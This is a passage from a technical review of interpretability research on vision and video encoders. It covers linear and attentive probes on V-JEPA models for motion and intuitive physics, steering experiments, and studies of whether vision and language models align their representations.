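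Sparse autoencoders did no better than the linear probe, mostly because the directions they had learned were poor. Replacing their encoder with a separate search for each input didn't help. This is another reason not to treat a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, such as the one for DINOv2, as a list of the model's true concepts.

LeJEPA's theorem avoids the problem by giving each variable its own dimension. When Klindt and colleagues' encoders had too few dimensions, they dropped variables instead of packing them together, but those variables were Gaussian and always active. Most visual concepts are absent from most images, which makes packing them into fewer dimensions much more practical. Klindt and colleagues leave open when a LeJEPA encoder would start packing variables this way.

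So far, the evidence that linear probes fail in this way comes from simulations. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% across eight text-classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe, but none of those tasks held out particular combinations of concepts. A test that does hold them out should be easier to build for images, because an experimenter can render a knife in a kitchen and in a street while changing nothing else.

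## V-JEPA 2: motion and physical plausibility in video representations

V-JEPA extends I-JEPA's training method from images to video. Video contains concepts that no single frame shows, such as which way an object is moving and whether its behaviour is physically possible. Several groups have looked for these concepts in V-JEPA, its successor V-JEPA 2, and video models trained to predict pixels, but the groups disagree about how much a linear probe can read.

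### How V-JEPA models learn and how researchers score them

V-JEPA cuts a video into blocks, typically 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides many of them. As in I-JEPA, a predictor estimates the target encoder's representations of the hidden blocks, but the loss uses absolute errors instead of squared ones. V-JEPA 2 scales this method up to about a billion parameters and more than a million hours of video.

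V-JEPA 2's best-known score is 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of 174 hand actions, such as pushing an object to the left. The score comes from an attentive probe with four transformer blocks, which is itself a small network. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that a single-layer attentive probe scores only 1.0 to 1.4 points lower on average across six tests. But the single-layer probe also weights patches by their content, so neither result shows that actions are linearly readable.

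Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, used linear probes to label individual patches and estimate their depth. V-JEPA 2 did poorly, scoring 24.4% on ADE20K segmentation compared with 55.9% for the largest DINOv3. They suspected that because the loss covers only hidden blocks, the encoder can store information about the whole clip in the vectors of visible blocks. V-JEPA 2.1 therefore applies the loss to visible blocks as well, and at several layers. A version of the same size as V-JEPA 2 scored 47.8% on ADE20K, and depth error on photographs of rooms fell from 0.642 to 0.350. Its attentive-probe score on hand actions barely changed (76.9%), so the headline scores did not reflect how little a linear probe could read from V-JEPA 2's individual patches.

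In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to averaged patch vectors to classify 30 types of hand action. Among four encoders of the same size, V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 did substantially better than VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder for video, and VideoPrism, which learns partly from text. The clips came from Something-Something v2, which is also part of V-JEPA 2's training data.

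### Surprise at impossible events

The first evidence about physics came from V-JEPA's own predictor rather than from probes. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave the predictor the start of a video, had it predict the representations of the next frames, and measured the distance between those predictions and the representations of the actual frames. They call this distance surprise. Each test item is a pair of nearly identical videos, one possible and one impossible. In one impossible video, a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears. The model is correct if its surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing scores 50%.

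V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a benchmark of simple computer-rendered scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other benchmarks. VideoMAEv2, tested in the same way on its pixel predictions, did little better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models asked to pick out the impossible video.

Accuracy depends on the kind of violation. A smaller V-JEPA scored 84 to 86% on IntPhys for objects that vanish, jump or change shape, compared with 51 to 52% for untrained networks. On GRASP, it scored 98% for objects that stay up without support, but showed no significant gain for colour changes, collisions or solid objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues gave each model the number of context frames that worked best for it on each property, so all of these scores are best cases.

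The ability doesn't require much data or a particular mask. A model trained on 128 hours of distinct video scored above 70% on every property tested. Hiding random pixels instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by about 5 points, compared with about 20 points for action classification.

IntPhys has since turned out to be an easy test. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic scenes with moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. The table gives the accuracy of the surprise measure on both benchmarks. Cosmos predicts an autoencoder's codes rather than pixels.

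| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Humans | – | 96.4 |

V-JEPA's large lead over VideoMAEv2 disappeared on the harder scenes, even though Bordes and colleagues reported the best of about a dozen settings for most models. Predicting representations helped with simple scenes, but there is little evidence that it helps with realistic ones.

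Surprise is a distance between two sets of vectors. It can be higher for impossible events even if the encoder has no direction for "impossible", so testing for such a direction requires probes.

### Physical information appears a third of the way through the encoder

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to the averaged patch vectors at every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 to classify IntPhys videos as possible or impossible. Accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, jumped to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the encoder, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not do so reliably.

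A probe that detected shuffled frames showed the same jump, but probes for object categories, hand actions and the number of objects in a scene did not, so the jump isn't a general effect of depth. Joseph and colleagues call the part of the encoder where the jump occurs the Physics Emergence Zone.

To find out which quantities become readable there, they rendered 392 videos of a single ball seen from above, moving in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Linear probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction became reliably readable only at the same one-third point. This is probably because a fast ball changes more pixels between frames than a slow one, whatever its direction, while finding the direction requires comparing different places in the image.

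The early layers contained signals about direction, but these were tied to particular locations. Around layer 8 of 24 in the Large encoder, probes became able to read direction from single patches. Probes trained on one half of the frame also began to work on the other half.

Probes for motion direction can succeed by reading an object's position instead. In *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), a linear probe read direction with 98.8% accuracy from V-JEPA and 97.4% from SigLIP, an image model, because the object's position at the first time step indicated its direction. Joseph and colleagues varied the starting positions over 4 metres, but their fastest ball travels about 4.7 metres during a clip, so its final position still partly indicates its direction. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, since position should be easy to read in the early layers, where direction was not. The other probes in *V-JEPA-LM*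 are more informative. On a three-way speed test, V-JEPA scored 86.7% and SigLIP scored 36.4%, close to chance. A probe for whether a video was running forwards or backwards scored 80.8% on V-JEPA and 65.1% on VideoMAE.

Training a model to predict representations isn't enough to make motion linearly readable. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) tested LeWM, a JEPA world model that encodes each frame separately. Linear probes explained 94 to 98% of the variance in position, but for velocity they did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. Two frames that show the same scene with opposite velocities are identical, so an encoder that sees only one frame can't tell them apart. The velocity probes also failed when they received two or three consecutive frames, perhaps because small errors in position outweigh the change from one frame to the next. V-JEPA 2 avoids the problem by processing many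 frames together.

Motion is also harder to read from videos with several moving objects. When Joseph and colleagues probed the velocity of individual objects in such videos, readability rose at the same depth, but the probes explained at most about a third of the variance, compared with 97% of the variance in direction for the single ball.

### Do motion and plausibility share directions?

Joseph and colleagues concluded that V-JEPA 2 doesn't reuse motion variables to judge whether an event is possible, the way a video game's physics engine would. They compared the subspaces spanned by the weight vectors of the motion and plausibility probes. The average angles between the motion and plausibility subspaces were 69 to 83 degrees, where 90 would mean that they were perpendicular. The subspace for direction was closer to the plausibility subspace than the one for speed was.

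We would expect these angles from random subspaces of the same sizes. In a space with *d* dimensions, a random *k*-dimensional subspace captures on average a fraction *k*/*d* of any other subspace. At layer 8, the direction probes spanned 136 of the 1,024 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.133, and the measured overlap was 0.129. For speed, the expected overlap is 0.027 and the measured overlap was 0.030. Direction therefore appears closer to plausibility than speed does only because its probes span more dimensions.

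Joseph and colleagues interpret the chance-level overlap as evidence that the subspaces are separate. But they fitted the two kinds of probe to different videos, and a few hundred videos are too few to estimate a 1,024-dimensional weight vector precisely. Noise alone would push the overlap towards chance. A useful control would be to fit direction probes to two separate sets of ball videos and measure the angle between the resulting probes.

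A second experiment provides better evidence. They blocked attention between nearby patches in the layers around the one-third point, then fitted the probes again.

| Attention blocked | Direction, R² | Plausibility | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Up to 3 patches or 1 time step away | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

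In the third row, the plausibility probe performs close to chance, while direction is still readable. In the last row, direction is barely readable, but the plausibility probe still works to some extent. The two probes must therefore depend on partly different information. Both need attention between nearby patches, which hardly matters for recognising objects in photographs.

### How many dimensions does motion direction need?

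Joseph and colleagues counted the dimensions as Yuhang Jiang did, by repeatedly deleting the probe's directions and fitting a new probe until the probes failed. They found about 20 dimensions for plausibility at the one-third point, and about 40 to 50 for motion direction, rising to 80 near the output. The counts vary with the details of the procedure, and another of their analyses gives between 14 and 136 dimensions for motion direction in most layers.

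The researchers then tried to steer the representation to make every ball appear to move at 90 degrees. Changing it along a single probe's axes left an average error of more than 80 degrees, while using the axes of all the probes together reduced the error to less than 0.5 degrees. They contrast this with language models, where a single direction in the representation can control refusal, and conclude that V-JEPA 2 encodes the direction of motion across dozens of dimensions.

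Part of the difference comes from the variable. Specifying an angle θ takes at least two numbers, such as cos θ and sin θ, because different angles can have the same cosine or the same sine. The cosine, for example, is 0 for both straight up and straight down. Each direction probe has two outputs, sine and cosine, so 25 probes account for 50 dimensions. The need for two numbers explains why one direction in the representation isn't enough, but it doesn't explain why more than one two-output probe is needed.

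Redundancy could explain the rest. In Yuhang Jiang's example, a vector stores a fact *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*). Repeated probing can count two directions, one for each copy, even though changing *y* moves the vector only along (1, 1) and deleting that direction removes all information about *y*.

Likewise, removing two dimensions from any representation is enough to eliminate what a linear regression can read about the direction of motion θ. The covariances of the coordinates with cos θ form one vector, and those with sin θ form another. Removing the plane these vectors span leaves no coordinate correlated with cos θ or sin θ, so on the same videos the best linear prediction of each is a constant. The count of 40 to 50 shows that direction can be read from the representation in many different ways, not that it needs that many dimensions.

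The steering results also fit this interpretation. The method solves for an activation from which all the steering probes output the target angle, so the error of less than 0.5 degrees isn't independent evidence. Joseph and colleagues also report a fairer test, which measures the angle with a separate probe fitted to other videos. This probe's average error was 82.9 degrees without steering and still more than 80 degrees after steering with a single probe, so that edit did almost nothing.

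Suppose a representation contains 25 identical copies of (cos θ, sin θ), and the separate probe averages them. If the ball is moving right and one copy is changed to "up", the average is (0.96, 0.04), which still points almost directly rightward. The table gives the average error over the eight directions.

| Copies or probes used for steering | Error in the example | Error in V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
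| 0 | 90° | 82.9° |
| 1 | 89° | above 50° |
| 5 | 81° | above 50° |
| 20 | 9° | 11.9° |

The example shows much the same pattern as V-JEPA 2, although its representation varies only within a two-dimensional plane. An edit along that plane would change all 25 copies at once.

Joseph and colleagues tried one two-dimensional edit. Many units in the encoder's MLP layers respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and their preferences form a ring that covers all 360 degrees. They report that changing only the plane of this ring did not steer direction effectively, but they give no figures. This result counts against the simplest version of the redundancy explanation. But an edit to the MLP units may leave other copies of the information untouched, since each MLP layer only adds its output to what earlier layers computed.

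A more direct test would take the difference between the average activations for two directions of motion and add it to the full activation, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. Running V-JEPA 2's predictor on the edited representation would then show whether the edit changes the model's prediction of the next frames as well as a probe's output.

### Other attempts to intervene

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* used differences between averages, among other methods, on 400 synthetic clips with eight directions of motion. A probe identified the direction with 96% accuracy at layer 4 of the Large encoder and 100% by layer 7, somewhat earlier than in Joseph and colleagues' work, possibly because choosing among eight directions is easier than estimating an angle.

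Ablating the subspace identified at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of ablating random directions, and about 5 times the effect on real videos, so the probes probably hadn't found an arbitrary pattern in the data. The subspace occupied 57% of the latent dimensions, which again suggests that the information is widely spread. Subspaces that were only moderately aligned with each other had nearly the same causal effect, as one would expect if the encoder stores direction redundantly. But the experiments intervened on the frozen encoder, so they don't show that V-JEPA 2's predictor uses the subspace in its forecasts.

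*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports that a single direction is enough to steer plausibility. The model was a Base VideoMAE, not V-JEPA 2. Alam trained a linear probe at layer 5 to recognise impossible IntPhys videos, scaled its weight vector to length one, and added it to every patch with strength α. The probability of "impossible" rose to 1 at α = 5 and fell to 0 at α = −5.

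However, the same layer-5 probe produced those probabilities. Its score after the edit is

$$w\cdot\Big(h+\alpha\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\Big)+b = w\cdot h+b+\alpha\lVert w\rVert$$

so a large enough α changes the answer whatever *w* represents. Alam also found that edits at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and took this as a sign that physics is localised at or before layer 5. But an edit at a later layer can't change a measurement made at layer 5. The probe itself was only 70.1% accurate, and it scored 69.8% at the first layer, which suggests that it relied partly on something simpler than physical plausibility.

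*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) uses a better criterion. It steers video generators along a probe's direction and counts how often a ball that would have rolled left rolls right in the finished video. Steering toward the left serves as a control, because it should change nothing. The method produced a usable probe direction for left versus right, though this covers only two directions of motion rather than the full range of angles.

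In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues steered camera motion in the representations of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. They got smoother results by moving along a curve fitted to a video's sequence of representations than by moving in a straight line. Similarly, Fel and colleagues found that straight lines between DINOv2's patch vectors soon leave the region where real vectors lie.

Work on text-generating models also shows why a readable direction may not control anything. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found directions that detect a concept but suppress it when added to the activations. In *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026), a linear probe read the direction of motion with 99.8% accuracy from a video-language model's vision encoder, yet the full model failed to answer questions about it.

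### Probes across three kinds of video model

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison of probes. It tests three generations of V-JEPA, two of VideoMAE, and LTX-Video, which generates video from text by removing noise step by step. It fits linear, MLP and attentive probes to each model.

One test used minimal video pairs, in which the two videos are similar but only one is plausible. A pair counts as correct only if the probe labels both videos correctly, which happens a quarter of the time with independent random guesses. The other test used IntPhys 2, where each scene has two possible and two impossible clips. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, which happens one time in six with random scores.

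| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | Pairs, linear | Pairs, MLP | Pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |
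| Guessing | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

On the pairs, V-JEPA scored 47.5% with a linear probe and 95.0% with an attentive one. Most of this gap must come from nonlinear coding, because the MLP probe scored 87.7% from the same averaged vector as the linear probe. In the image encoders, part of a similar gap could come from the attentive probe's ability to select the relevant patches.

On IntPhys 2, VideoMAE had the highest attentive-probe score, but its lead is uncertain because the test set had only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs. In one of those runs, V-JEPA 2 beat VideoMAE by 78.4% to 76.5%. When Punzo and colleagues compared encoders of the same size, most differences between V-JEPA and VideoMAE were not statistically significant, but V-JEPA had a significant lead on the pairs.

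In the first of three controls, they trained the attentive probe on random labels, which cut its scores to between 8 and 20% on IntPhys 2 and between 9 and 17% on the pairs. The pair scores are below 25% because a probe that can't tell two similar videos apart gives both the same label and gets the pair wrong.

The second control replaced each video with a single repeated frame. V-JEPA's MLP score on the pairs fell from 87.3% to zero, so still images aren't enough to answer them correctly.

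The third control shuffled the frames, with less consistent results. V-JEPA's attentive probe still labelled 72% of the pairs correctly, and V-JEPA 2.1's score on IntPhys 2 did not change. Much of what these probes detect therefore doesn't depend on the order of events. For instance, an object that vanishes appears in fewer frames, whatever their order.

### Why studies disagree about linear readability

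The results look contradictory partly because each study used a different measure.

| Study | Model and readout | Test | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | V-JEPA 2, linear probe | IntPhys, single videos | 85–95 | 50 |
| Alam | VideoMAE Base, linear probe | IntPhys, single videos | 70 | 50 |
| Punzo and colleagues | V-JEPA 2, linear probe | IntPhys 2, scenes of four | 39 | 17 |
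| Punzo and colleagues | V-JEPA 2, linear probe | Minimal pairs | 48 | 25 |

Musa and colleagues reach the most negative conclusion. Their lightweight probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 detected camera motion with an AUROC above 0.9 but stayed near chance on intuitive physics. Joseph co-authored both studies, and the models are from the same families, so the test probably matters more than the encoder.

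The pair test may also underestimate what is linearly readable, because the probe has to use the same threshold for every scene. Suppose the plausible and implausible videos score 3 and 2 in one scene, and −1 and −2 in another. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but with a threshold of 0 it labels one video in each pair wrongly, so it fails both pairs. IntPhys 2 avoids this problem by comparing clips only within a scene. An MLP probe can learn a different rule for each type of scene, which may be one reason it did much better on the pairs.

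Plausibility is hard for a linear probe to read because it usually depends on a combination of facts. In one IntPhys 2 scene, a ball rolls down a path that may be blocked by a brick. The ball should change course if the brick is there and roll straight on if it isn't. Suppose an encoder stores whether the brick is there as *o* and whether the ball changes course as *c*, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. A linear probe gives each clip the score $w_1o + w_2c + b$.

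| Clip | *o* | *c* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible, hits the brick | 1 | 1 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* |
| Possible, rolls straight on | −1 | −1 | −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* |
| Impossible, passes through the brick | 1 | −1 | *w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* |
| Impossible, turns for no reason | −1 | 1 | −*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* |

The scores of the two possible clips add up to 2*b*, and so do those of the two impossible ones. The two possible clips therefore can't both score higher than both impossible ones, so the probe would get every such scene wrong, even though each fact has its own direction. A linear probe can succeed only if the encoder has already combined the two facts. The linear scores of 31 to 51% on IntPhys 2 suggest that all six models combine them for some scenes. The jump at one third of V-JEPA 2's depth may be where the model combines them for the simpler scenes of IntPhys, which have a similar four-clip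 design.

A probe can score highly on IntPhys without finding a general direction for "impossible", because the benchmark has only three kinds of violation and a probe trained on all three can learn a separate cue for each. When Alam trained a separate VideoMAE probe for each kind, the angles between the probes' directions were 76 to 86 degrees, though each probe had few training videos. Training a probe on vanishing objects and testing it on objects that change shape would show whether V-JEPA 2 has a direction that covers both.

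## Do vision models and language models arrange concepts alike?

A linear probe tests one concept in one model. Researchers can also compare two models by checking whether both represent the same things as similar. If an image encoder and a language model arranged concepts such as dogs, kitchens and cars the same way, a direction found in one might carry over to the other, and methods for reading or steering language models might also work on vision models.

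### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge towards one shared model of the world, whether they learn from images or text, because both are produced by the same underlying reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we perceive is a shadow of such a reality.

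They tested it on 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. A vision model encodes the pictures and a language model encodes the captions. The two sets of vectors have different lengths and coordinates, so nobody can compare them directly. The mutual nearest neighbours score compares who is close to whom instead. If $N_k^a(i)$ is the set of *k* pictures closest to picture *i*, and $N_k^b(i)$ the set of *k* captions closest to its caption, the score is

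$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^a(i)\cap N_k^b(i)|}{k}$$

The score is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both models. Random neighbours give a score of about *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of neighbours compared and *n* is the number of items. Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, so random neighbours would score about 0.01. Their scores reached about 0.16, and better language models tended to score higher.

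The score depends on how many similar items the collection contains. Suppose it contains a Beetle facing left, a Mini facing right and two dogs. With *k* = 1, the two cars are each other's nearest neighbours in both models, as are the two dogs, so the score is 1. If a Beetle facing right and a Mini facing left are added, the left-facing Beetle's nearest neighbour is the left-facing Mini in the vision model, which groups the cars by pose, but the other Beetle in the language model, which groups them by name. The two models now give different neighbours for every car. With *k* = 3, however, each car's neighbours are the other three cars in both models, so the neighbours match again for every car.

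### Larger collections and several captions per picture

Real models behave much like this example. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLlama while enlarging the collection that the neighbours come from.

| Collection | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million items | 0.001 | 0.008 |

A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop isn't just a property of the measure. When *k* stayed at 1% of the collection, the score for DINOv2 and OpenLlama hardly changed as the collection grew. The original test with 10 neighbours out of 1,024 also used about 1%, so it mostly measured agreement on broad categories. With a million items, the advantage of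 better language models disappeared at *k* = 10 and returned when *k* was 1% of the collection.

A photograph can also have many valid captions, and a caption can fit many photographs. When Koepke and colleagues added up to 12 generated images for each caption, the score fell. An image's nearest neighbour was then often another image for the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour still described a different scene. They treat this as a flaw in the measure, and a version that adjusts the neighbourhood to the local density stayed stable.

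They also compared complete rankings of distances on ImageNet, using generated captions. DINOv2 and DINOv3 ranked the distances between pictures similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.82. Between vision and language models, the correlation was 0.75 with only the three strongest components of each representation and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Captions longer than 100 to 250 words brought little further improvement, so missing detail in the text doesn't explain the whole gap.

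Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but organise the details differently, though some of their figures fit this less well. Within single ImageNet classes, agreement between vision and language models reached 77 to 85% of the level between vision models. For the averages of whole classes, it was 0.79, compared with at least 0.94 between vision models, or about 84%. Relative to agreement between vision models, agreement between vision and language models was therefore not clearly worse within classes than between them.

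### What remains after calibration

Researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 36 have 864 pairs, and the best of 864 chance results is higher than a typical one. Larger models have more layers, which could make them appear to align better.

Gröger and colleagues introduced a correction in 2026, which You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, also use. They shuffle which caption belongs to which picture, find the best pair of layers again, and repeat this many times. If *T* is the real score and *c* a level that the shuffled scores rarely exceed, the calibrated score is

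$$\max\left(\frac{T-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

With *T* = 0.14 and *c* = 0.03, for example, it is 0.11. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration largely removed the growth with model size from several measures that compare distances or correlations across the whole dataset, but the growth in mutual nearest neighbours remained.

This suggested that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. You et al. argue that the important distinction is between which items are related and how far apart they are. To test this globally, they connected each model's items with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. The share of links common to two models also persisted after calibration and generally rose with model capability.

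They then required the lengths to agree as well. If a shared link has length $d_1$ in one model and $d_2$ in the other, after rescaling, it counts as

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\ln d_1-\ln d_2|}{\tau}\right)$$

Lengths of 0.5 and 0.6 give a weight of 0.83 when τ is 1, and practically zero when τ is 0.01. As τ shrank, the scores fell and more capable models no longer scored much higher than the others. Some fall is inevitable because a 20% difference in length cancels a link at the stricter settings. The loss of advantage is more informative, because it means that better models agree more about what belongs together but not much more about distances. This matters for concept directions, which depend on distances and angles as well as on neighbours.

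### How high is a score of 0.14?

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an alignment score of 0.143 between DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia pictures, close to the 0.135 for DINOv2 and OpenLlama. By comparison, pairs of vision models scored up to 0.538, and two language models scored about 0.5. The match between vision and language appeared mainly in later layers, and about 100 dimensions of the language model's representation were enough to preserve most of it.

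Caption quality strongly affected agreement. On two datasets with captions that people wrote for the purpose, DINO encoders paired with text-embedding models scored above 0.3, higher than the image and text halves of CLIP, which was trained on matched image-text pairs.

Caption quality may also explain a disagreement about whether language models keep aligning better with vision models as they become more capable. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models with higher reasoning scores no longer aligned better with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia captions. Herbst and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between alignment and general knowledge on those captions (0.46), but a stronger one on detailed human-written captions (0.66). The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. The Wikipedia captions therefore seem to hide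 the trend because they are noisy, not just because they are short.

Video encoders align with language models at least as well as image encoders do. In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 85 vision models on 1,024 short videos, each captioned by ten people. With one caption per video, the best alignment score between an image model given a single frame and a text model was about 0.21. Averaging DINOv2's representations over several frames raised it to about 0.22. Of the encoders trained without text, VideoMAEv2 scored highest, so learning to predict pixels doesn't prevent a model from aligning with language.

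More frames and captions at test time raised the scores to nearly 0.4 without any further training. Zhu and colleagues fitted a formula to this improvement. For VideoMAEv2 with $n_f$ frames and $n_c$ captions, it is

$$0.41 - 0.15\,n_f^{-0.75} - 0.13\,n_c^{-1.30}$$

This gives 0.26 for 16 frames and one caption, and 0.38 for 16 frames and ten captions. The corresponding formula for DINOv2 gives 0.24 and 0.36. Most of this gain comes from the captions, probably because ten people together mention more of what a video shows.

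The alignment depends less on the order of events. In a test with coloured shapes, language models tended to place "a red circle appears after a blue circle" closest to the same sentence with the colours swapped, which has the opposite meaning. On real videos, describing the events in the wrong order lowered the alignment only slightly. A high alignment score is therefore weak evidence that a video model and a language model represent motion or causation alike.

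### A proof that separate JEPAs should agree

The experiments so far don't explain why models that never share any data would arrange concepts alike. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that this must happen under certain conditions.

In an idealised world, every scene produces an image and a caption. One JEPA learns from pairs of images whose representations should match, and another from pairs of captions. Suppose both sets of pairs link the same scenes with the same probabilities. If we replace each image and caption with the scene behind it, the two training problems become identical. If that problem has only one solution, apart from rotations, the two encoders can differ only by a rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove this uniqueness for a loss that forces the outputs to be uncorrelated with equal variance,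 as long as every feature that fits in the output is more predictable than every feature left out.

The result depends on what the pairs have in common. Suppose a text encoder has two outputs and three features to choose from, with these correlations between the two members of a pair:

| Feature | Two masked copies of one caption | Two people's captions of one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.9 | 0.8 |
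| Place | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Writing style | 0.8 | 0 |

A text encoder trained on masked copies of a caption keeps the animal and the writing style, since these are the most predictable. No rotation can match the writing style to anything in the photograph. If the encoder is instead trained on captions of the same photograph by different people, it keeps the animal and the place, which an image encoder can also learn. The same mismatch arises when an image encoder is trained on crops, because two crops of one photograph share its camera angle and lighting, which no caption determines.

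DINOv2 learns from crops, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will align with language. An experiment by Balestriero and LeCun supports this reading. When they trained small image encoders on different frames of a video clip instead of crops of one frame, the encoders' alignment with a text encoder rose from 0.059 to 0.067. Their alignment with DINOv2 fell from 0.144 to 0.132, as one would expect if models align more closely when their training pairs are more alike.

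The proof assumes that an image and its caption each determine the whole scene, although a caption omits most of what a photograph shows. It also covers only JEPAs without a learned predictor, which excludes I-JEPA and V-JEPA. In the same analysis, next-token prediction resembles a JEPA that pairs the start of a document with its continuation, but the solutions to next-token prediction can differ by more than a rotation.

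### Describing images with a decoder that learned only from text

If DINO's representations differ from those of a text encoder mainly by a rotation, one rotation should let a text model describe pictures. Balestriero and LeCun built such a system. They trained a text encoder as a JEPA on groups of texts about the same image, then trained a decoder, on text alone, to reconstruct a caption from its embedding. To describe a picture, they compute its frozen DINO embedding, multiply it by a matrix that can rotate the space and drop dimensions but not stretch any, and pass the result to the decoder. The matrix was fitted on 30,000 image–caption pairs from Flickr and is the only part that learned from such pairs.

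After this step, the average cosine between the embeddings of a picture and its caption was only about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees, so the decoder had to tolerate large errors. It was trained on embeddings with added random noise three times as long as the embedding itself. The expected cosine between the noisy embedding and the original is 1/√(1 + 3²), or about 0.32.

They measured the results with CIDEr, which scores how closely the wording resembles captions written by people. A version whose decoder was trained on Flickr and COCO captions scored 0.668 on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, though the matrix was fitted without any COCO pairs. With a random rotation it scored 0.038, so the decoder wasn't simply writing captions that fit any picture. The best version combined DINOv2 and DINOv3 embeddings and scored 0.838. Comparable systems that use CLIP, which was trained on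 400 million image–text pairs, score up to 0.918.

They also replaced the rotation with more flexible maps, fitted on the same pairs:

| Map from image to text | Flickr | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.504 | 0.802 |
| Any linear map | 0.531 | 0.635 |
| Two-layer MLP | 0.498 | 0.585 |

The unrestricted linear map did slightly better than the rotation on Flickr, where it had been fitted, but much worse on COCO. Its extra freedom helped only on the dataset used for fitting, which is good evidence that the rotation reflects a real correspondence between the two spaces.

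The decoder receives only a linear function of the DINO embedding, so the embedding must hold much of a caption's content in a form that survives a linear map. But the decoder is nonlinear, so the experiment doesn't show that each word has its own direction. Visual information also reached the text side indirectly, because the experiment required knowing which texts describe the same image, and in the best version an image captioner built on CLIP had written most of those texts.

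A separate test avoids both image–caption pairs and generated captions. Balestriero and LeCun reran a method by Schnaus and colleagues that finds a rotation using only the shapes of the two clouds of points. With DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, they used the resulting map to sort small photographs into ten named categories with 83.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. With 100 ImageNet categories, the correct name was among the top five 47.6% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The broad arrangement of categories must therefore be similar enough in the two models to match categories with their names.

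### The Jacobian lens

Two models could arrange concepts alike and still use them differently. Comparing how they use concepts requires knowing how a change inside each model affects its output. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each word in a language model's vocabulary, the direction at an inner layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text.

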